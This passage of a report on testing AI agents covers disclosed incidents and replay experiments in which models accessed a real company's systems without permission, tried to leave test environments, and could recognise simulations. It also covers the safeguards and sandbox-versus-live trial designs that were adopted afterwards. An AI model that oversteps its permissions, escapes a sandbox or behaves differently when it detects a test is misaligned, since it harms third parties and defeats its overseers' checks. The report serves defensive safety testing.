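The three incidents disclosed in July involved six runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 more runs of the same mixture would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including another such run. Yet when Anthropic recreated the conditions, in which some signs pointed to a real setting, others pointed to a simulation, and there was no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did severe harm in most runs. Some of that increase comes from the simulation, in which another program tries to provoke bad behaviour. Still, choosing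 the right conditions evidently matters much more than adding runs, as it does when engineers look for the rare pair of faults that stops a service.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers, and briefly paused its own. It now blocks attempts to leave the test environment as they happen, ends the run and alerts a person. Outside testers must check before every test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and state what the model may do. The rules should be instructions, such as not to use the internet, rather than claims that there is no internet. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, and that OpenAI did so for two weeks.

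An experiment by Anthropic supports the rule about instructions. Anthropic replayed the record of Opus 4.7's run from the point where the model had found the real company. With the record unchanged, the model went on to access the company's systems in 69 per cent of runs. Adding a registration record that showed the business was long established barely changed the figure, to 67 per cent. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced it to 23 per cent, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. The model already knew that the company was real and had assumed that it had permission.

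Anthropic also tested safeguards that had not been in use. Its automatic check for coding agents would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Testers therefore need more than one barrier. They should also try the command that ends a test before relying on it.

### Sandbox tests and limited live trials

A sealed copy of the system is the only acceptable place for faults that might lead an agent to delete data or attack somebody. Researchers can run hundreds of trials there, restore everything afterwards and test conditions that rarely arise in use. However, the copy is less realistic than real use. In Anthropic's simulations, a model plays the people, and the agent may recognise the test if their messages read like a model's writing.

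A trial on the live system involves real customers, data and errors, but it cannot safely measure rare harm. Ruling out a 2 per cent rate of harm takes about 149 runs without harm, and if the rate were 2 per cent, those runs would harm three customers on average. Live trials are therefore suitable when the fault's worst plausible result is easy to undo, as with a delayed calendar search, when few users are involved, and when the agent has only the permissions it needs for the task. Using test accounts, as Uber does on its apps, gives further protection, although an agent might recognise them.

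Engineers can replay recorded work from real customers and block every action that would change anything. The requests are real, but the rest of the record still reflects the agent that produced it. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations with another model's messages, and the original model's style still affected how realistic the result looked.

Sandbox tests and live trials are most useful together, because a live trial of a harmless fault can show how well the sandbox matches real use. If an agent repeats a timed-out calendar search in 90 per cent of sandbox runs but only 60 per cent of live ones, engineers have reason to doubt the sandbox results for payments too.
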